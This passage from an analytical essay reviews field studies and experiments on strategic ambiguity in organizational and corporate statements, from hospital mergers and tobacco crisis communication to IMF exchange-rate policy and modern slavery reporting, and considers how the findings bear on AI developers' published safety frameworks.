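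This complicates the prediction that unified diversity breaks down when a decision has to be made. People at the hospitals avoided a dramatic break by not making a final decision. An AI developer could do something similar by ordering another round of tests each time a model came close to a threshold. An honestly uncertain developer might also order more tests, so an observer would have to ask whether the company had said beforehand which result would settle the question.

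What people had to give up under the agreement probably explains the difference between BizEd and the hospitals. An academic who praised exchange programmes for three days lost only that time, while a hospital that hands, say, its heart surgery to another site may never get it back. If so, ambiguity works best for joint action that is temporary and requires little sacrifice. Halting work on a promising model would require a substantial sacrifice, and would be hard to reverse if a rival got ahead in the meantime.

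Denis and colleagues expect escalating indecision mainly where power is diffuse and interests diverge, and more often where leaders are reactive, resources are uncertain and the time horizon is long. Frontier AI developers meet only some of these conditions. Their interests diverge and nobody is sure what future models will do, but a chief executive can usually end an internal argument, which no single hospital could do.

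Ambiguity can also lead to too much action. Abdallah and Langley (2014), in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, studied a cultural organization whose strategic plan relied heavily on the word "relevance". The plan applied the word both to the organization as a whole and to the works it produced. At first the ambiguity energized people, because they could act on their own interpretations of the strategy. Over time it led to internal contradiction and overextension.

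The likely mechanism is that an ambiguous goal motivates people to start projects but doesn't help them choose between projects when money runs short. Suppose an education team expands its school visits because schools make the organization "relevant", and a digital team builds an online archive for the same reason. Both can cite the plan, and nobody can use it to refuse either of them. Abdallah and Langley suggest that an ambiguous strategy may therefore contribute to its own breakdown, and that organizations may go through cycles of adopting a strategy, stretching it too far and looking for a new one.

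The studies of the hospitals and the cultural organization are the best field evidence that the benefits of ambiguity fade, a pattern that the 2025 review by Selivanovskikh and colleagues extends to all four of its aims. The benefits faded for different reasons in the two settings. At the hospitals, the details left out were the hard part of the decision, and somebody eventually had to settle them. In the cultural organization, people did act, but their actions interfered with each other.

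That review advises organizations to start vague and become explicit later. The management scholars Dennis Gioia, Rajiv Nag and Kevin Corley defend starting vague in an article whose abstract appears in Business and Management INK's *Visionary Ambiguity and Strategic Change* (2012). They argue that a vague vision lets people see their local goals as part of a larger one, which reduces political opposition to change. They add that sometimes the way out of an ambiguous situation is to introduce more ambiguity first. They consider vagueness much less useful once the organization needs more precise goals to carry out the change.

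This argument draws on organizational and political concepts and was not tested in the field. The hospital evidence suggests it overlooks that people who signed because the details were missing have good reason to object when the details are restored. Leaders can follow the advice only if they still have enough power or trust to impose a precise meaning on people who agreed to a different one.

### An ambiguous message to outsiders

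In the business school, the hospitals and the cultural organization, the arguments were mainly internal, whereas safety frameworks also address outsiders. The closest parallel among the field studies is New Zealand's Foundation for Research, Science and Technology, the country's main public funder of science, which began to describe its funding as "investment" during a major restructuring. In *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, Leitch and Davenport (2002) argue from this case that ambiguity can help a public body manage competing demands and encourage varied, creative responses from the people it deals with.

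A metaphor suits this purpose because it allows different readings without being meaningless. To a scientist, "investment" might promise patient support for work that pays off in twenty years. A finance official might take it to mean demanding returns and selling whatever isn't performing. The word still pointed in a definite direction, and Leitch and Davenport's *The politics of discourse* places the funder's campaign within a broader marketization of New Zealand science. The funder could also use vague language to signal where it was heading while it was still working out its internal policies and procedures, so the vagueness reflected uncertainty as well as strategy.

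Davenport and Leitch returned to the case in 2005 and described the ambiguity as a way of delegating authority. The funder left research organizations to work out what the new approach meant for them, and many responded creatively. Others, including universities, resisted openly or passively. Davenport and Leitch also warned that this arrangement tends to revert to the ordinary relationship, in which a funder sets restrictive rules and applicants reluctantly comply, which is another way the benefits of ambiguity can fade. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity* quotes their view that ambiguity is appropriate when goals are unclear, when stakeholders are uncooperative and have the power to resist, or when success depends on stakeholders' creativity.

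The second of those conditions fits AI developers reasonably well, but the third fits badly. A research institute that reads "investment" in its own way can act on that reading, for example by designing a new kind of project. A regulator who reads "pause" in a safety framework as a firm promise can't make the company pause by reading it that way. The framework describes what the developer will do, so most of its readers can only form expectations. That removes much of the creative benefit Leitch and Davenport found and leaves the risk of disappointment.

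### Who gets to settle the meaning

Someone eventually has to say what ambiguous words require, and who does so matters a great deal. Two documents from a small cooperative pub, given the pseudonym Owen's House, show this unusually clearly. The pub had no boss. A collective of ten to twenty workers ran it with a nine-member board, and customers could become owners by buying shares. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (Edenfield, 2018) draws on a two-year study of the pub's documents and meetings, and on interviews with five people who had worked there or served on the board.

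The pub's founders disliked hierarchy and wrote job descriptions that reflected this. The lead bartender's one-page description asked for someone who would "have some skills as a manager" but use them in the least hierarchical way possible. It included no system of review and didn't explain how the job fitted with the others. Three people did the same inventory and bookkeeping. Some bills went unpaid because, although everyone knew who was supposed to pay them, nobody knew who had to make sure it happened. The pub nearly closed in April 2014.

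The workers and the board responded by replacing three of the jobs with two co-managers, whose duties they set out precisely. One of the new descriptions ran to five pages. This created a second problem, because having two supervisors seemed inconsistent with the pub's bylaws, which committed it to "collective worker management". The directors argued fiercely about the phrase. They recognized that they ought to update the bylaws, which required a vote of the members, but they held no vote. Instead, they came to read "collective" in a more abstract sense that allowed for managers, and never officially recorded the change.

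Edenfield treats the ambiguity in the job descriptions as a failure and the ambiguity in the bylaws as a success, because the flexible wording let the board act quickly and may have saved the business. The wording probably did help, but members had a right to vote on changes to their bylaws, and the ambiguity of one word let the board make a change without asking them. A member who had bought a share because the workers managed the pub together might not call that a success. Edenfield is open about having worked at the pub since 2012 and joined its board in 2013, but the favourable verdict on the board's decision still comes from a board member.

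The Owen's House bylaws are the clearest example in these studies of leaders having room to reinterpret a text. They also suggest that leaders will use that room when amending the text is difficult. Changing the wording meant organizing a vote in the middle of an emergency, while reinterpreting it took no effort. An AI developer can usually amend its own framework without asking anyone outside the company, so it has less need to reinterpret the text quietly. That need grows if an open amendment would bring bad press or awkward questions from a regulator.

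Edenfield proposes that how well ambiguity works depends on whether a text addresses an individual or a group, whether its subject is concrete or abstract, and on the organization's size and how fast it is growing. A safety framework's opening principles resemble the pub's bylaws, while its rules about who runs a test and who can stop a launch are more like the job descriptions. Vagueness in those rules could be dangerous even if nobody meant to mislead, because several people might each assume that someone else was responsible for stopping the launch.

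The people at Owen's House who reinterpreted the text were trying to rescue something they all shared. The communication scholar Annette Markham was more critical of strategic ambiguity at work. In *Designing Discourse* (1996), she found that it served managerial control. An instruction that seems to give employees freedom can leave them guessing what the manager really wants, and responsible for the mistake if they guess wrong.

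*Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity* describes a 2007 study by Sillince and Mueller of a project team of middle managers. Senior managers made statements that could mean either that the team had real authority or that they themselves remained in control. The team assumed it had real authority and expanded its role. When the project failed, the senior managers said they had always meant to stay in control and blamed the team, an example of what Eisenberg calls deniability. The team also changed its story, describing its role as modest.

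Gioia, Nag and Corley don't really contradict Markham, because they ask whether ambiguity helps a change succeed and she asks whom it serves. Sillince and Mueller's senior managers could have said that it did help the change and did serve them, until the project failed. Vagueness can also make failure harder to see. Jarzabkowski and colleagues recount a 1998 study by Zbaracki of "total quality management", a fashionable method for reducing defects. The term was so loose that people could declare the method a success because of one good project and overlook five that had failed. A developer whose framework doesn't define failure could judge its safety record just as selectively, perhaps without noticing.

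### What case studies can and cannot establish

Field researchers are good at finding out how people interpret a text and how that affects what they do. A questionnaire sent to BizEd in February 2005 might have shown solid support for accreditation, while one sent a few months earlier or later might have shown indifference. Only a researcher who returned repeatedly could learn that the same academics held both views and switched between them depending on the occasion.

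These studies provide much weaker evidence about cause, because nobody knows what clear wording would have done. If the hospitals had kept the details in their statement, they might have settled the matter in a year or walked out of the first meeting. The cultural organization might have overextended itself even with a precise plan, since many clear strategies also become outdated. Owen's House comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it replaced vague job descriptions with exact ones. But it also merged three jobs into two and put someone in charge, all under the threat of closure, so we can't attribute the recovery to the new wording alone.

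We also can't tell from these studies how often ambiguity fails. Jarzabkowski and colleagues chose BizEd because it had an ambiguous goal, which is a sensible way to study how ambiguity works but can't show how common it is or how it usually turns out. Researchers are unlikely to spend three years studying an organization that adopts a vague goal and forgets it a month later, or one where the vague wording causes no trouble and nobody thinks about it again.

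Most of the settings, such as universities, hospitals and cooperatives, also spread power widely, and their leaders have to persuade people they cannot command. This may be less true of AI companies. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity* calls for research in more structured organizations. The findings should transfer better to a developer's dealings with outsiders, such as regulators and customers, whom a chief executive cannot order to agree on what a policy means.

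The biggest practical obstacle is access to drafts. By comparing earlier drafts with the signed version, Denis and colleagues could show that the hospitals' negotiators made their text vaguer on purpose. The public sees only the versions of a safety framework that the company has approved, so outsiders have no drafts to compare.

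## Studies of ambiguous statements under outside scrutiny

The academics at BizEd risked little by being vague, since nobody could sue them over the meaning of "international". A court or regulator can punish a company for what it says, so deniability matters much more in statements to outsiders. Researchers have studied such statements by tobacco companies, a hamburger chain, large suppliers to the British government and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

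### Keeping questions open in a crisis

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The word "believed" gave them deniability, because it is much harder to prove that someone lied about a belief than about a chemical. Federal prosecutors investigated them for perjury but never charged them.

The communication scholars Robert Ulmer and Timothy Sellnow examined the tobacco industry's defence in a 1997 article. The industry kept questions of evidence, intent and responsibility open by disputing whether the science was conclusive, whether companies controlled nicotine levels to keep people smoking or only for taste, and whether the harm was the fault of manufacturers or of adults who chose to smoke.

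These arguments fit together badly, because smokers could hardly have accepted the risk knowingly if the evidence was still unsettled. But the argument about evidence was enough for a smoker who wanted reassurance, and the argument about choice could sway a juror deciding whom to blame. *Embracing Left and Right* (2009) describes another tobacco firm, which responded to a 1997 lawsuit by embracing both political poles around it and using its critics' arguments in its own defence.

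Jack in the Box is a harder case, because the company knew very little at first. On 15 January 1993, health officials in Washington State told the chain's president that its hamburgers were at least partly responsible for an outbreak of E. coli food poisoning, which can kill children. Sellnow and Ulmer recount in *Ambiguous argument as advocacy in organizational crisis communication* that three children under the age of three died within a month. One had eaten at Jack in the Box, another had probably caught the infection from a child who fell ill after eating there, and nobody knew how the third became infected. Some of the chain's restaurants had spread the illness and others had not.

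Customers, regulators, shareholders and doctors all wanted an explanation, and a company that accepted full responsibility too quickly would have faced lawsuits. Honest uncertainty, legal caution and strategic ambiguity would each have led to vague press releases in the first week. Sellnow and Ulmer also counted contradictory, vague, equivocal and indecisive arguments as ambiguous, a definition so broad that it would cover what almost any company says in a sudden crisis.

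*Consistent questions of ambiguity in organizational crisis communication* (2000) returns to the case and asks whom the ambiguity served. It judges the company's response ethically questionable on evidence, intent and the "locus" of responsibility, because the response favoured people with a financial stake over everyone else and left the public less able to deliberate. Shareholders may gain if the cause stays uncertain until the lawsuits are over, but a parent buying dinner needs to know straight away whether the hamburgers are safe.

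Their verdict depends heavily on timing. A press release that left the source of the infection open on 16 January could have been honest, but the same wording after the test results arrived would have been deliberately ambiguous.

### Statements that a law requires

Company statements on modern slavery resemble safety frameworks more closely than crisis press releases do. A company writes them about its own conduct, in its own words, because the law requires it to publish a statement. The Home Office's *Transparency in supply chains* explains that section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires commercial organizations that operate in the UK and have a turnover of £36 million or more to produce a statement every financial year. They can either set out what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains, or confirm that they have done nothing.

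Meehan and Pinnington (2021), in *Modern slavery in supply chains*, analysed the statements of 66 strategic suppliers to the British government. They compared these with 20 documents on what Parliament and the government wanted the law to achieve. The aim was for companies to change how they buy and to work with suppliers on the problem. According to *Reading between the lines*, the University of Liverpool's summary of the research, only 5% of the companies (about three) demonstrated sufficient action.

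Meehan and Pinnington identified three techniques, which an invented statement can illustrate:

> We have found no instances of modern slavery in our supply chain. All suppliers must comply with our code of conduct. We carry out checks on high-risk suppliers with whom we deal directly.

They call the technique in the opening sentence *defensive reassurance*. The company gives an impression of good practice without evidence, or without saying anything specific to slavery. This was the most common technique. Many companies reported finding no incidents and concluded that their processes were working. But a company can truthfully report this either because there were no incidents or because it hardly looked, and the reader can't tell which.

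The code of conduct *transfers responsibility*. A large buyer can use its commercial power to write the duty into its suppliers' contracts, then treat slavery as the suppliers' problem. Meehan and Pinnington found very few examples of real collaboration. The contract also distracts from the buyer's own contribution, since its demands for lower prices and faster delivery may push suppliers to exploit their workers.

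*Scope reduction* limits how much of the supply chain the company has to examine. The invented company checks only direct suppliers that it considers high-risk, so it doesn't check a farm three contracts away. Real companies also narrowed the task itself, involved fewer staff, or used spending thresholds and geographic boundaries to assess fewer suppliers.

All three techniques delay action by implying that the current approach is enough. If the checks work, the company has no reason to change how it buys and can publish much the same statement next year.

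However, some of this is probably not ambiguity in Eisenberg's sense. "We check suppliers we deal with directly" has a clear meaning, and a careful reader will see what it omits. It becomes ambiguous only if some readers think the statement as a whole covers the entire supply chain, and Meehan and Pinnington did not ask readers how they understood it. Much of what they found could equally be called selective disclosure. The 5% figure also measures what companies reported, so it would miss a company that did a lot but described it badly.

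The law's second option, which let a company that had done nothing comply by saying so in one sentence, makes their interpretation more plausible. Such a company didn't need to add vague, reassuring claims to comply, so legal caution can't easily explain them. This suggests that the claims were meant for other readers, such as customers, investors or the government department deciding on the next contract.

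A later study by Pinnington, Benstead and Meehan gives some support to the idea that the companies were simply uncertain about suppliers they had never met. Its summary, the University of Liverpool's *Transparency in supply chains (TISC)*, reports that companies wrote better about their own structure, processes and training than about matters outside the firm. Fewer than half reached even a basic standard on risk, due diligence and performance measures. But relatively few described any effort to find out which firms were in their supply chains. *Reading between the lines* suggests this is because a company that looks for slavery may damage its reputation by finding it.

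A company can therefore be honestly uncertain because it has chosen not to find out, which weakens the contrast between honest uncertainty and strategy. For example, an AI developer that runs a few short tests can truthfully write that it has found no sign of a dangerous capability. Readers need to know how thoroughly the developer tested to judge that statement.

Publication alone did little to improve the statements. Pinnington and colleagues note that companies don't have to follow the official guidance, so nobody has much control over the content. They add that even Australia's 2018 law, which lists what a report must cover, leaves the rest voluntary. Meehan and Pinnington recommend further legal liabilities, stronger enforcement and clearer guidance. They also want government buyers to ask what a supplier is not doing, instead of just checking that it has published a statement. The British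 law binds companies less than California's SB 53, which obliges AI developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

### How the IMF avoided a quarrel

Sometimes an organization is vague to outsiders because the people who control it disagree. The IMF's founding treaty requires it to exercise "firm surveillance" over its members' exchange-rate policies. But for most of the 1990s, the IMF had no clear position on whether developing countries should fix their exchange rates, for example to the dollar, or let markets set them. Van Gunten (2017), in *Washington dissensus*, argues that the IMF was vague because its powerful member states disagreed, as did economists.

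Van Gunten read the minutes of the IMF's Executive Board, where directors represent the member countries, and interviewed former officials. At a 1990 meeting, directors with about 43% of the votes, including those from France, Italy and Germany, gave strong or qualified support to fixing a currency's exchange rate to bring down inflation. Directors with 37%, including the American, British and Japanese ones, were critical. The staff leaned towards floating currencies. An internal review found that their recent country reports had assessed floating currencies favourably in 76% of cases and fixed ones in 28%. But in their paper for the Board, the staff wrote that the right choice depended on each country's circumstances and did not specify which circumstances mattered.

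"It depends on the country" is arguably closer to open discretion than to ambiguity, because everyone on the Board could see that the staff had committed to very little. Van Gunten defines strategic ambiguity more broadly, as a deliberate lack of clarity about a policy.

Van Gunten also considers the objection that the staff were vague because the question had no known answer. The staff had written that economic research had reached no consensus, and the American director agreed. Van Gunten replies that the paper won over the German director, who had previously criticized the staff. He adds that some staff were deeply dissatisfied with the Fund's position, and that Michael Mussa, the Fund's research director, described a "pact of mutual non-aggression" among Board members.

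These replies are not conclusive. The German director may have agreed because there were no easy answers, and Mussa joined the Fund in 1991, after the meeting, and published his description in 2007. The internal review is better evidence because it shows that the staff's preference was much stronger in practice than in the paper. An internal report written after Mexico's currency collapsed in 1994 is stronger evidence still. It concluded that IMF staff had concealed their diagnosis in obscure language. They must have had a diagnosis to conceal, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

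The vagueness limited conflict on the Board for a while, but it made the Fund less able to warn countries in trouble. In Brazil, the staff recognized fairly early that the currency was overvalued and advised a change, but they backed down when the government resisted with support from several major member states. Van Gunten argues that a formal policy would have made it easier for the staff to insist.

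After these failures the IMF tried to be clear. Stanley Fischer, its second-highest official, promoted the "bipolar view", which held that developing countries should either let their currencies float freely or fix them very firmly. The rule was precise, but the evidence for it was weak. The case for firm fixing in large economies relied almost entirely on Argentina, whose system later collapsed. The Fund also applied the rule inconsistently. In Russia, its managing director recommended a firmly fixed currency while its staff recommended a floating one. When the Board discussed the bipolar view in 1999, directors with only 26% of the votes supported it. The staff brought it back less than two months later, and a mainly European coalition blocked it.

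The IMF's experience shows that a precise rule can be a compromise, just as an ambiguous one can. If nobody has good evidence for the rule, an organization may commit itself firmly to the wrong thing. An AI developer would run the same risk if it published an exact test score as its threshold without knowing what the score meant.

Van Gunten acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of divisions among member states from the effect of divisions among economists, because both were present throughout. The same difficulty arises with safety frameworks.

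The record is clearer for later negotiations at the IMF, where drafts show that softer wording was a compromise. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007), early drafts of a 2007 decision treated "fundamental exchange rate misalignment" as a sign of instability. China and other developing countries objected, so the negotiators moved the phrase to a later section on situations that "might indicate the need for discussion with a member".

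OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026) takes a harsher view of the Fund's conduct in the early 2000s, accusing it of using constant rewrites of its principles to avoid doing its job. If that is fair, it complicates the prediction that strategic leaders reinterpret a text without changing its wording, because an organization can also put off applying a rule by continually revising it.

### Is deniability wrong?

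In a 1997 article on the ethics of strategic ambiguity, Jim Paul and Christy Strbiak were concerned with deniability and blame. Suppose a sales director tells staff to "do whatever it takes" to meet a target. An employee who falsifies an order can be dismissed, while the director can say that nobody mentioned fraud. The director benefits from the ambiguity while the employee takes the blame, much as the project team did in Sillince and Mueller's study.

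Ulmer and Sellnow instead ask whether the audience can still make an informed choice. They take this test, called "significant choice", from the communication scholar Thomas Nilsen. Under this test, people choose freely if they have the best information available when they must decide. A company may leave several explanations open if each is still plausible and it shares what it knows about each, but it may not use partial or slanted information to make an explanation seem plausible. They concluded that the tobacco industry failed this test.

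A company could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it hides a danger from customers and later accepts all the blame, it has not shifted responsibility, but the customers never had a real choice.

Defenders of ambiguity reply that precise language can be disrespectful too. When groups hold different values, a precise statement imposes one group's view on the rest, while an abstract one lets each keep its own. Leitch and Davenport defend the New Zealand science funder's language partly because it encouraged diverse responses. A more practical defence is that a clear statement made early may be wrong. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, several spokespeople for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave the public a message that seemed fragmented, and the agency appeared to lose credibility. A more guarded statement might have given it time to establish the facts.

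The appeal to plural views is reasonable for questions of value, such as what it means for a hospital to put patients first, but not for facts that the company has and its audience lacks. People can't hold equally valid views about what temperature a restaurant cooked its hamburgers to. Readers of a safety framework may reasonably differ about how much risk is worth taking, but only the company can tell them whether it intends to withdraw a model that is already on sale. If it knows, respect for different values doesn't justify leaving the answer vague.

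All of this assumes that audiences accept the denial, which experiments can test. It also assumes that critics can find out what the company knew.

### Inferring motives from who gained

Ulmer and Sellnow, like Meehan and Pinnington, infer that if vague wording helped a company, the company probably chose it for that reason. The inference is often sensible, but it can be wrong, because a vague statement that a junior employee copied from last year's template protects the company just as well as one that an executive carefully planned. Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the reporting of 100 companies and found that most modern slavery statements were fragmented and lacked a clear focus, and that they often contained boilerplate, according to FM magazine's *UK's FRC highlights reporting obligations on modern slavery*.

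Researchers can ask the people involved. In *Learning to see modern slavery in supply chains through paradoxical sensemaking*, Pinnington and Meehan (2023) studied construction managers to find out why corporate responses to the Act had been so disappointing. The managers justified inaction, including to themselves, and passed responsibility back to legislators. Pinnington and Meehan call this "convenience framing". It differs from a plan to mislead because the managers seem to have believed their own excuses. Such people could write a text that has all the effects of strategic ambiguity, even though nobody made the conscious decision that the definition requires.

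Communication staff are better placed to know about deliberate ambiguity, because wording is their job. Ina von der Wense and Olaf Hoffjann studied how common the practice is, how practitioners use it and how they judge it ethically. The remark that became their title, *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out*, suggests that an organization stays vague so that it can later claim it meant whatever turned out to be right. But the speaker said "they", and people may be more willing to describe this habit in others than in themselves. For *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication*, Gulbrandsen interviewed a company's communication department about how its staff produce ambiguity around engagement and responsibility, which is closer to a first-hand account.

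Drafts can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Heller (2007) compared four successive drafts of a speech that Geoff Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, recorded for employees around the world in April 1996, when the tobacco industry was facing lawsuits, whistleblowers and a government investigation. Heller used a computer program to help compare the drafts paragraph by paragraph, and argued that such comparisons can show whether a speaker intended to manipulate an audience. If a writer replaces a plain sentence with an ambiguous one, the drafts show that the plain sentence was available, but not why the writer rejected it.

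## Experiments on how people use and receive ambiguous messages

Experiments can show more about why speakers choose their wording than drafts can. Researchers control what speakers know and what they stand to gain, so a change in wording has fewer possible causes. They can also give a clear message to one group of readers and an ambiguous one to a similar group. Nobody could make that comparison with the Canadian hospitals, which signed only one merger agreement.

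### Ambiguity as "character insurance"

In the 1970s Williams and Goss tested how listeners respond when a speaker is ambiguous about an issue that divides them. As Koniak and Cwalina (2022) recount in *Does it pay to avoid speaking straight about controversial issues*, listeners agreed more with the ambiguous message than with a clear one, and rated the ambiguous speaker higher on character, including honesty and reliability, though not on competence. Williams and Goss called ambiguity "character insurance" because it protects the credibility speakers would lose by saying something the audience rejects.

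Their explanation was that listeners think only of the meanings that suit them. If a politician asks for "a responsible energy policy", an opponent of nuclear power thinks of closing reactors and may never consider that the politician might want to build more. Eisenberg later used much the same process to explain unified diversity. Pleasant-sounding words probably help. *Purposeful Ambiguity as a Persuasive Message Strategy* (Wilson, 1971) defined purposeful ambiguity as very abstract language with positive connotations, which would fit "responsible scaling" rather well.

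Other experiments suggest the opposite. Hamilton found that ambiguity makes speakers seem less dynamic, which makes them seem less competent and, in turn, less credible. In *Interpretations of messages the influence of equivocation, face concerns, and ego-involvement* (2001), 463 participants judged equivocal remarks more polite than plain criticism, but less honest and less competent. In *Interpretations of messages the influence of various forms of equivocation* (2005), 354 people read about a classmate commenting on a poor speech, and they also judged the plain critic more honest and competent than the vague one.

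The studies probably disagree partly because they compared ambiguity with different things. Williams and Goss compared an ambiguous speaker with one who had clearly taken the side listeners opposed, and the ambiguous speaker looked better. The studies of criticism compared ambiguity with a frank remark that many people would respect. Ambiguity can protect a speaker, but it can also lose the respect that frankness would earn, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

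### A physicist who won't take sides

Koniak and Cwalina compared an ambiguous speaker with one who agreed with the reader and one who disagreed. For their first experiment, they asked members of a Polish research panel whether they were for or against building a nuclear power station. They kept the 343 who had an opinion, of whom 146 were for it and 197 against.

Each participant read one of three messages from a supposed Nobel-winning physicist. All three gave the same arguments for the power station, such as cheaper electricity, and against it, such as the problem of storing waste. The physicist also declared support for nuclear power at the beginning and end of the pro message, declared opposition in the con message, and gave no opinion in the ambiguous message. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the physicist and how competent the physicist seemed, on scales from 1 to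 101.

Koniak and Cwalina report results separately for supporters and opponents. The last column of the table is calculated from their means, not reported by them, and assumes a hypothetical audience with equal numbers of each.

| Rating | Message | Supporters | Opponents | Average for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Pro | 75.5 | 43.5 | 59.5 |
| Agreement | Con | 54.3 | 72.0 | 63.2 |
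| Agreement | Ambiguous | 66.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Competence | Pro | 73.1 | 55.4 | 64.2 |
| Competence | Con | 56.8 | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| Competence | Ambiguous | 63.6 | 60.8 | 62.2 |

The ambiguous message spreads agreement most evenly, although the con message wins slightly more agreement overall. Supporters and opponents are 32 points apart after the pro message, 18 after the con message and only 9 after the ambiguous one. The less satisfied group gives the pro message 43.5, the con message 54.3 and the ambiguous message 57.2. A speaker should therefore prefer ambiguity to avoid an angry faction, but take a side to get the highest total agreement.

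Even the ambiguous message's advantage with the less satisfied group is uncertain. Its lead over the con message is less than three points, and each mean is based on roughly 50 to 65 readers, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

On these figures, the ambiguous message has the highest average only when supporters make up between about 55% and 60% of the audience, and then by less than one point. So ambiguity is a poor way to maximize agreement if the speaker knows who is listening. It makes more sense for a speaker who doesn't know, or who must avoid losing either group.

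On average, readers rated the ambiguous physicist's competence two to three points lower than that of a physicist who took a side. This gap comes from readers who would have shared the physicist's opinion. Supporters rated the ambiguous physicist about 9 points lower than one who agreed with them, and opponents about 12 points lower. Readers rated the ambiguous physicist slightly higher than one who disagreed with them, but Koniak and Cwalina could not distinguish that gain from chance. They also found no significant difference between the three messages when they combined supporters and opponents, so the average gap is weaker evidence than the 9- and 12-point gaps.

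### Agreement without trust or votes

The second experiment used a fictitious member of parliament and a proposal to guarantee women a number of seats. Of the 238 psychology students who took part, 176 supported the proposal and 62 opposed it. On a seven-point scale of agreement, the same calculation for an even split gives 3.8 for the pro message and 4.7 for both the con and ambiguous messages. Here the less satisfied group's agreement was clearly highest for the ambiguous message, at 4.6, compared with 3.8 for the con message and 2.4 for the pro message.

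But participants rated the ambiguous politician less trustworthy, at 2.99 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for the one who opposed the proposal and 3.28 for the one who supported it (the second difference fell just short of statistical significance). Williams and Goss expected ambiguity to act as insurance for a speaker whose audience disagrees, but readers who disagreed with a politician's stated view trusted that politician no less than one who wouldn't give a view.

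The ambiguous message didn't win votes either. Opponents of the proposal rated their willingness to vote for a politician at 4.00 out of 7 if the politician agreed with them, 2.44 if the politician was ambiguous, and 2.33 if the politician disagreed with them. Among supporters of the proposal, the message made no significant difference. An AI developer may care more about whether engineers take its jobs and customers sign its contracts than about whether they agree with its policy, and agreement is a poor predictor of that kind of support.

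This is hard to apply to Eisenberg, though, because Koniak and Cwalina studied a different kind of ambiguity. In what they call argumentative ambiguity, every argument is clear but the speaker leaves out the conclusion, and an attentive reader can see that something is missing. Eisenberg was more interested in abstract words that readers interpret in their own way without noticing, as the opponent of nuclear power does with "responsible". People may distrust a speaker who visibly omits a conclusion but still trust one who uses abstract words, which could explain why Williams and Goss found a benefit to the speaker's perceived character that Koniak and Cwalina did not. A framework that lists considerations for and against a pause resembles Koniak and Cwalina's messages, while one that promises "appropriate" action resembles Eisenberg's abstractions.

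### Appeals to several audiences

Similarly, an advertisement tailored to one kind of customer usually persuades that customer better than a general one, but it may put off everyone else. In *The Use of Ambiguous Messages as a Strategy*, Banerji, Reimer and Roland tested this with 154 participants choosing credit cards. They defined the audiences by how people control their finances and compared ambiguous messages with tailored ones that either matched or did not match the reader.

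They found some evidence that ambiguity can help a message appeal to several audiences at once, but only under certain conditions. This fits the Polish figures, where agreement with the ambiguous message fell between agreement with the welcome message and with the unwelcome one. Choosing a credit card is also an easy case for ambiguity, because customers' readings don't conflict the way an investor's and an employee's readings of "pause" do.

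Another experiment used statements from organizations in a crisis that combined an apology with a denial. People interpreted the same statement differently. Each reader settled on one dominant interpretation, and those who took the statement as an apology reacted more favourably than the others. This is good evidence that a contradictory statement can split an audience, as the tobacco companies' arguments may have done.

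For an automaker, people who interpreted the mixed statement as an apology even responded better than people who received a plain apology. This comparison is unfair, so it doesn't show that companies should mix their messages. The researchers randomly assigned the statements, but not how people interpreted them. Readers who already felt generous towards the automaker were probably more likely to see an apology, so this group may have started out friendlier than the group that received the plain apology. A fairer comparison would count everyone who read the mixed statement, including those who saw a denial.

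The results for a nonprofit organization also count against mixing. People who received a plain denial responded better than people who read the mixed statement as a denial. The researchers had expected integrity to matter more for a nonprofit and product quality more for a carmaker. AI developers sell a product and also ask the public to trust their motives, so it isn't clear which of the two they resemble more.

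### Speaking vaguely when someone is watching

*What happens in vagueness* (2025) reports a game designed to test why people choose vague words, which experiments on reception can't show. A player called the schemer could team up with an accomplice to take money from a third player, the mark. The schemer first had to recruit the accomplice with a message, sometimes while a "cop" was watching.

Schemers were more likely to send the vague message "Some things are better left unsaid" when the cop was watching, and the accomplice usually joined them anyway. In a second experiment, where schemers wrote their own messages, they were again vaguer in front of the cop, and the vaguer messages again worked.

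This is close to a pure test of deniability, because the accomplice and the cop receive the same words, and the schemer wants the accomplice to understand them and the cop to be unable to prove anything. It doesn't support unified diversity, because the plan depends on the accomplice working out exactly what the schemer means. By Eisenberg's definition, the message was fairly clear to the accomplice and ambiguous only to the cop. A safety framework would work this way if investors knew from private conversations how little the company would give up, while a regulator had only the published text.

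### Saying "probable" instead of 57%

A milder temptation than theft may be more relevant to most people who write company policies. Suppose an expert knows that an event has a 57% chance of happening and wants the audience to think the chance is higher. Saying "66%" would be a lie, but "it is probable" might persuade the audience just as well, and the expert can defend it afterwards.

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments on this temptation and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 500 senders and 500 receivers. Each sender saw what share of the balls in a box were red, and a receiver had to guess the chance of drawing a red one. In the main version, the sender prepared one message with a number and another with one of 13 words or phrases, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", then chose which to send to the receiver.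 Sometimes the sender earned more if the receiver's guess was accurate, and sometimes if it was high or low.

Senders chose words instead of numbers 14% of the time when they gained from an accurate guess, 35% when they gained from a high guess, and 40% when they gained from a low one. Other senders chose between an exact number and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". They chose the range 22% of the time when they gained from accuracy, and just over half the time when they gained from persuasion. Since a range is still numerical, senders who want to persuade seem to be drawn to imprecision itself.

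The motive to persuade was enough on its own to more than double senders' use of words. Honest uncertainty can't explain the increase, because senders could see the share of red balls equally well whatever they stood to gain.

Senders also misstated the chance more often with words than with numbers. To measure this, Thaler and colleagues asked senders what number they thought others would take each word to mean. Among senders who gained from a high guess, 26% of the numbers and 49% of the words overstated the chance by more than three percentage points. Among those who gained from a low guess, 26% of the numbers and 50% of the words understated it by that much.

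An earlier version of the article, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), includes a simple model of why this happens:

> sender's payoff = α × guess − β × (guess − truth)² + γ, if the message could be true

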